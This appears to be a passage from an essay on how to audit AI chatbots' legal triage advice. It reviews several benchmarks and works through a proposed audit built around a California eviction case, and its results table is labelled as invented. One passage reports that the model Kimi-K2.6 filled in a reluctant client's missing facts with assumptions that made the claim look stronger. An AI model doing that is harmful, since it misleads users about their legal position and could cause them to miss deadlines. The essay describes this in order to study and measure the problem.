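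Zhang and colleagues call this the wrong legal route, meaning the wrong legal theory rather than the wrong place to seek help. This error is closer to a misdiagnosis than to bad triage. The client probably needs an employment adviser soon under either theory, so the model might still have given good advice about what to do next. DLawBench doesn't ask for such advice, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have given it.

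Each case runs with four types of client. The models did worst with clients who were reluctant to talk or who deferred to the lawyer, and had much less trouble with those who challenged them. In one case with a reluctant client, Kimi-K2.6 filled in missing facts with assumptions that made the claim look stronger. Doing this in triage would be dangerous if the missing fact were the date on a letter.

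Legal experts agreed with the grading models on 95.5% of 422 sampled decisions (kappa 0.85). The experts checked how the models applied the criteria but did not check whether the criteria were right, and the benchmark treats the court's view of each case as correct.

### The same question twenty times

All of these tests depend on which answer the system happened to give. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how much answers vary when the same question is repeated. They took 500 US federal appeals decided by two-to-one votes and had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked three other models which side should win, repeating each question 20 times and using settings meant to keep the answers as constant as possible.

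Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. Much newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are out of date. They also count a question as unstable even if only one answer in 20 differs. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time has a 64% chance of being caught out at least once in 20 attempts:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

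It matters more to users how often two people with the same problem would get opposite answers. If a model favours one side in 14 of 20 runs, that would happen 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models disagreed. Both answers could meet the standard of defensible advice, and an audit that asked the question only once would not reveal the conflict.

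However, a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. Claude 3.5 was far more consistent than GPT-4o but agreed with the court about as often (53% and 54%). Someone who gets the same reply twice from a chatbot also can't conclude that lawyers would agree. The judges had split on all 500 questions, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on 447 of them.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested only models' answers about who should win. They did not test whether a model whose answer varies would still consistently tell the person to take the same step, such as filing an appeal by Friday.

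### What none of the tests measured

The table shows which parts of the advice each test scored.

| Test | Urgency | Where to seek help | Legal correctness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reviews by Moorhead and colleagues | Not separately | Not separately | As part of overall competence | No |
| Wills study by IFF Research | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nevada audit by Porcaro and colleagues | Not separately | Partly, as a next step | Yes | Yes, potential harm |
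| Georgia Appleseed | Only through harm flags | Yes, referrals | Yes | Yes, potential harm |
| Vals AI | No | No | Yes | No |
| DLawBench by Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | No | No | Only as agreement with the court | No |

None of these results compares how soon a system told someone to act with how soon experts thought they should, so there is no legal equivalent of the under-triage and over-triage rates for symptom checkers. The harm ratings come closest, but they group missed deadlines with other kinds of harm and don't count needless referrals.

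The tests also don't measure how far lawyers agree on urgency. Moorhead and colleagues had two reviewers mark some of the same files, and Vals AI had at least two evaluators for each answer, but these reviewers and evaluators were judging finished work. If several lawyers had read the bailiff case separately and written down how soon the person needed help, an auditor would know whether a chatbot's answer of "this week" was a mistake or one side of a reasonable disagreement.

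None of the AI tests followed people to find out what they did with the advice. The English study recorded how 82,705 closed cases ended, including whether the client received money or kept their home, but it covered only people who had reached an adviser. It would miss anyone who ignored a letter until the deadline passed because someone had told them it could wait.

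## How would an audit of legal triage be built?

An auditor could adapt the medical method by separately scoring the points that lawyers can look up and the points they argue about. Nobody seems to have applied the whole design below to legal advice, but many of its steps have been used elsewhere.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Take cases from what people really write | Tested with symptom checkers |
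| Change one fact at a time | Used in the ChatGPT Health test |
| Vote independently, then discuss | Common in medical audits |
| Read everyone's reasons, then judge again | Tested on language labels, not on legal advice |
| Calculate the number of cases | Standard statistics |
| Use a legal urgency scale and a list of routes | Proposal |
| Score settled and contested points separately | Proposal |
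| Publish first votes and dissents | Proposal |
| Date the answer key and retest | Proposal |

### A tenant in Visalia

The worked example is a tenant in Visalia, a city in Tulare County, California. A landlord there who wants to evict someone has to file a court case called an unlawful detainer. The test message might read:

> I rent an apartment in Visalia, California. There's been no hot water since May. I told the handyman but never wrote to the landlord. I stopped paying in July and got a three-day notice. On Monday, August 3, a man handed me a Summons and a Complaint for unlawful detainer. Today is Thursday, August 6. Can you help me write my landlord a letter explaining why I didn't pay?

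The tenant asks for a letter, as many people in the JUSTICE survey did, so the system has to raise the deadline itself. According to *Unlawful Detainer (Eviction)* (2026), a Tulare County Superior Court packet for tenants, writing to the landlord or the court is not enough, and the tenant has to file a form called an Answer. If the system writes a persuasive letter but doesn't mention the form, the tenant could lose their home.

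California Courts' *What do these papers mean?* gives the official deadline. A tenant who receives the papers in person has ten court days to file, which exclude weekends and court holidays. Day 1 is the day after the papers arrive, so this tenant's day 10 is Monday, August 17. If the server had left the papers with someone else at the apartment and mailed a copy, the tenant would have ten calendar days plus ten court days from the mailing. With an August 3 postmark, the deadline would be Thursday, August 27.

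If the tenant misses the deadline, the landlord can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a trial. Default judgments are common and hard to reverse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2347 (Kalra)* (2024), an analysis of the bill that set the current deadline, cites data suggesting that about 40% of eviction cases ended in default when tenants had only five days.

### What is settled and what is contested

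The tenant's defence is that the landlord didn't keep the apartment habitable. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4320. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction, lists hot running water among the requirements. But the failure must be "substantial", and a problem that began only after the tenant stopped paying and received the notice doesn't excuse the earlier missed rent. Here the water failed first, which helps the tenant.

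The case is harder because the tenant told the handyman about the problem. Outside eviction cases, California's Supreme Court has limited the landlord's duty to problems the landlord knew about or should have found by a reasonable inspection. The notes to the jury instruction describe the law on this point in eviction cases as "unsettled". A landlord's lawyer could argue that telling a handyman isn't telling the landlord. A tenant's lawyer could answer that it is, or that the landlord didn't need to know. Even if the defence succeeded, the tenant would still owe whatever the court thought the apartment was worth without hot water.

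| Part of the advice | Reference answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | File an Answer by Monday, August 17 | Settled |
| Risk | The landlord can win by default | Settled |
| Where to get help | The court's self-help centre or legal aid | Settled, but may change |
| Whether the defence succeeds | Arguable; depends on how serious the problem was and whether the landlord had to know | Contested |
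| Whether to fight, negotiate or leave | Depends on the tenant's aims and money | Contested |

The contested rows don't affect the deadline. California Courts recommend filing an Answer even if the tenant plans to negotiate or move out immediately.

The deadline isn't always this clear. California Courts' *What happens if your tenant files a response*, a page for landlords, says that a tenant can challenge how the papers were delivered. In the test message, a man hands over the papers, which avoids the problem. The audit should also include cases where delivery is disputed. In those cases, the reference answer should be that the tenant should act by the earliest plausible date and get advice about the challenge.

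### Urgency levels and routes

The urgency scale below measures how soon the person should take the first step, such as calling an adviser. The filing date is a separate item in the answer key.

| Level | When to take the first step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today, or when the office next opens | The sheriff has posted a lockout date |
| 2 | Within three court days | Eviction papers arrived this week |
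| 3 | Within 30 days | A rent increase starts in two months |
| 4 | No set date, unless a named event happens | The tenant wonders if the lease allows a cat |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and a pilot should check whether lawyers find them natural. The Visalia tenant is probably at level 2, but some lawyers would say level 1 because legal aid may not have an appointment for days. If the panel considers both levels reasonable, the audit should count both as correct.

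Medical scales often combine urgency with a place, since "emergency department" means both "now" and "hospital". In law the same office may handle today's crisis and next month's question, so the auditor should record the route separately. A reply can name more than one:

- The court clerk, to file a form or ask for a fee waiver
- The court's self-help centre
- Free legal aid
- A private lawyer
- The sheriff or police
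- Official forms and guides, without further help

The Tulare packet shows why these shouldn't all count as "get legal help". Staff at the self-help centre explain forms and procedure for free but can't give legal advice. Central California Legal Services gives free help with landlord-tenant problems, but only to people who meet its financial criteria. A reply that sends a well-paid tenant only to legal aid names a real service, but one that may turn them away.

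### Changing one fact

Each variant changes one fact and leaves the rest of the message alone.

| | Original message | Papers arrived on July 23 | Landlord texts that he will change the locks tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer due | August 17 | Today, August 6 | August 17 |
| Urgency | Level 2, perhaps 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| First step | Contact the self-help centre or legal aid | File the Answer at the courthouse today | Call the sheriff to check for a court order |
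| Chance that the defence succeeds | Contested | No change | No change |

The July 23 variant can expose a dangerous error caused by outdated knowledge. Before 2025, tenants had five court days to file. A system that still uses that rule would give the original tenant a deadline of August 10, which is wrong but fairly harmless because the tenant would file early. In the variant, the same mistake puts the deadline at July 30, so the tenant may conclude that the case is already lost and give up on the last day they could still file.

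In the lockout variant, the urgency comes from a threat outside the court case. California Department of Justice's *Know Your Rights as a California Tenant* states that a tenant can be evicted only by court order and that a landlord may not lock a tenant out. *Can My Landlord Lock Me Out?*, from the tenants' organisation Tenants Together, recommends calling the sheriff's department to find out whether a lockout is court-ordered. There shouldn't be an order three days after the papers arrived, but checking is still worthwhile because some landlords falsely claim to have delivered papers and the tenant may have lost an earlier case without hearing of it. The system should also remind the tenant that the Answer is still due on August 17, because the tenant may forget it after receiving a frightening text.

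Both variants make the problem more urgent, so a system that treated every change as a reason for more urgency would pass. The auditor also needs changes that make the problem less urgent, such as papers left with a roommate and then mailed, which move the deadline to August 27. The delivery date has no bearing on the hot-water defence, so if a system's assessment of that defence changes with the date, something is wrong with its reasoning.

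### The panel

A panel of nine could have three lawyers who represent tenants, three who represent landlords, and three people with court experience, such as a retired judge and self-help staff. All nine should know local practice. Stanford Legal Design Lab mentions court help staff, legal aid attorneys and hotline operators as people to interview about landlord-tenant answers. These groups know what tenants ask, but landlords' lawyers probably know better how quickly a landlord requests a default and are more likely to spot the weak points in a defence.

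Each member would first read the case alone and write down:

1. the best urgency level, and any other level they would accept
2. suitable routes
3. the filing date
4. the chance that the defence succeeds
5. any advice that no competent adviser would give
6. their reasons

The auditor saves these votes before anyone talks. The members then read each other's reasons with names removed, discuss the case and vote again in private.

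Kopka and Feufel recommend that panels discuss disagreements until they reach consensus. This works for the filing date. If eight members write August 17 and one writes August 13, the ninth has probably counted weekends and will correct the mistake. Discussion works less well for estimating the defence's chance of success. If the tenants' lawyers put it at 60% and the landlords' lawyers at 30%, the auditor should publish both estimates and the reasons for them.

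The panel also needs a rule for what counts as contested. It could count a point as contested if a member still gives a different answer after the discussion and most of the others accept that a competent lawyer could give that answer. If they reject it, the majority answer stands, but the dissent stays in the published record, which could be useful if a court later agrees with the dissenter.

### Dating the answer key

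Every entry in the key should list its source and the date someone last checked it. A correct key from December 2024 would have given this tenant five court days to respond. That answer became wrong on January 1, 2025, when the deadline changed, as the San Francisco Rent Board announced in *Unlawful Detainers will require a 10 day response starting January 1, 2025*.

Old answers stay online long after the law changes. The January 2024 version of the state's own form, Judicial Council of California's *Summons—Eviction* (2024), gives tenants five days. So does Tenant Law Group's *Resources for California Tenants Facing an Unlawful Detainer* (2025), a law firm's handout from August 2025, eight months after the change. An auditor who copied the deadline from that handout would mark correct answers as errors. Checking the court's current page against the statute is safer. FindLaw's *California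 Code, Code of Civil Procedure* (2025) reproduces the statute with the ten-day rule.

Court decisions can change the contested part too. In June 2025, the California Court of Appeal held in *Eshagian v. Cepeda* (2025) that a three-day notice was invalid because it didn't make clear when and how the tenant had to pay, or that he would otherwise lose the home. California Apartment Association's *Updated notices now available following court ruling* objects that the court relied on the absence of details the law hadn't historically required, such as the start and end dates of the notice period. But AAGLA's *The Takeaway in the Matter of Eshagian v. Cepeda*, from a landlords' association in Los Angeles, tells members that trial courts will follow the decision. A panel might have called this defence weak in May 2025 and strong in July. The Visalia tenant also received a three-day notice, so a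 system deserves credit for asking what the notice said.

The auditor should check the answer key before each round of testing and rerun the affected cases when a statute, a leading decision or a local service changes. When a new model version comes out, the auditor should rerun every case. Companies can update a chatbot without announcing it, so a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, is a sensible backup. The auditor also has to move the dates in the messages forward each time, or a chatbot that knows today's date may tell the tenant that August 17 was months ago. Some cases should stay unpublished so that developers can't train on them.

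### How many cases?

Suppose the system makes no dangerous error in 60 urgent cases. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely can get through 60 cases by luck. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 60 independent cases is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

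The rule of three gives nearly the same answer with less work. After n cases without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which here is 3/60 = 5%. With 45 cases, the minimum that Kopka and Feufel recommend, the bound is between 6% and 7%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 cases without a failure.

Whether a 5% failure rate is good enough depends on how many people use the system. The Senate committee cites an estimate of at least 140,000 eviction cases a year in California. If a tenth of them led a tenant to ask the same chatbot, and it failed 5% of the time, 700 tenants would get dangerous advice. NCSC's *Responsible by design*, a training session from a national organisation for state courts, covers how to set an acceptable error rate based on what a tool is for, who uses it and how often humans make mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured the human error rate for eviction triage, so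 the auditor should give some of the same cases to a court help desk. Even with that figure, someone has to decide how much harm to accept. Duke Law quotes Keith Porcaro, who led the Nevada audit, as unsure that anyone has yet found the right balance of benefit and harm.

The arithmetic works only if the cases are independent. Sixteen versions of one message mostly test the same thing sixteen times. The design effect measures how much information the repetition wastes:

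design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of versions of each case, and r is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. With 16 versions and r = 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.9 = 14.5. Four cases with 16 versions each make 64 prompts, but they provide only as much information as 64 / 14.5 = 4.4 independent cases. If the system passed all 64, its failure rate could still be nearly 50%.

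The emergency part of the ChatGPT Health test had this structure, with 64 responses to four vignettes. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.6 between responses to the same vignette, so the 64 responses provided roughly as much information as six independent cases. This estimate is rough because there were only four vignettes.

A reasonable plan is 60 urgent situations (levels 1 and 2), 40 less urgent ones, and two variants for each of 20 urgent situations, or 140 messages in total. The variants show whether the advice changes when it should, but they shouldn't count towards the 60. At six minutes a message, each panel member would need 14 hours.

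The situations should come from real requests to help desks or legal aid and cover every stage of an eviction. One tenant might have only a notice, while another has a lockout date a week away. In Tulare County, the second tenant can still ask the court to cancel a default judgment, but must do so at least two days before the lockout. Another case could be a person who lives in the apartment but isn't named in the court papers. They can file a form to join the case, but filing as a precaution could hurt them, because if the landlord wins, the eviction goes on their record as well.

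The auditor should also send each message several times. Kopka and Feufel list the variation between replies to identical text as an open problem, but their usual remedy for conflicting results, a majority vote, would be a mistake here. If one reply in five contains the dangerous advice that a letter is enough, the case would pass a majority vote even though a fifth of tenants would get that advice. It is better to fail a case if any reply is dangerous. Even then, an error that occurs in 10% of replies would show up in a set of five only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

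### A results table

The results in this table are invented. The last column shows how a system would score if it answered every message with "see a lawyer today".

| Result | System | "See a lawyer today" |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous errors** | | |
| Told someone to act too late | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gave other advice on the panel's "never" list | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| **Settled points** | | |
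| Gave the correct filing date | 41 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Explained the risk of default | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Changed its advice correctly in the variants | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| **Contested points** | | |
| Explained what the result depends on | 38 of 55 | 0 of 55 |
| Predicted a certain win or loss | 9 of 55 | 0 of 55 |
| **Needless escalation** | | |
| Urgency above the accepted range | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
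| Sent to a lawyer when another route was enough | 21 of 70 | 70 of 70 |

The table deliberately has no total, because a developer could then offset two tenants' missed deadlines with well-written answers about hot water. Any report should begin with the two late answers, including the full replies, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 10% for two failures in 60.

An auditor could also measure other qualities. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* groups its criteria into six categories, including presentation, bias and the sources the tool uses. These are worth including, but in separate rows, for the same reason.

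### Who decides what is settled?

Separating settled points from contested ones is itself a legal judgment, and it can be wrong. An auditor who treats the deadline as settled, for example, assumes that the papers were properly served, which a tenant's lawyer may dispute. The judgment also affects the scores. A developer with a careless system would benefit if the panel called nearly everything contested, because more of the system's answers would then count as defensible.

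The panel has to make this judgment, but it can do so before seeing any replies and publish its votes. Readers who disagree could then move a point to the other column and recalculate the results. The auditor should do the same for the points with the closest votes and report whether the conclusions change. In an ordinary audit with one reference answer per case, the auditor makes the same judgment without showing it, by treating every point as settled.

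This doesn't protect against a mistake that all nine members share. For triage, though, many disputes about the line have little practical effect because the tenant can usually file by the earlier date.

### Would sending everyone to a lawyer score well?

The other objection is that an audit this concerned with missed deadlines rewards systems that send everyone to a lawyer. This would be fair if the auditor published only the dangerous errors, because in the invented results, sending everyone to a lawyer beats the real system on that measure. But it scores zero on every settled and contested point that calls for an explanation, and it escalates needlessly in every case where needless escalation was possible.

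Such advice would also fail many of the people who followed it. WFDD's *Legal Aid of North Carolina launches AI tool* (2024), a public radio report, says that more than 90% of low-income Americans may be unable to get enough legal help with civil disputes. If the Visalia tenant calls three offices, gets no appointment and doesn't know about the August 17 filing date, the referral will have done little for them. Knowing the date and the name of the form would help even if no lawyer calls back.

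The harder problem is that the panel may also favour a referral in every case, as Georgia Appleseed did. One remedy is to limit how many people the panel can refer. If local legal aid could take 30 of the 100 people in the test, the panel would have to choose the 30 who most need a lawyer and name another route for the other 70, as in the table. The legal aid office should supply the number, and the panel would have to choose again when the office's funding changes.
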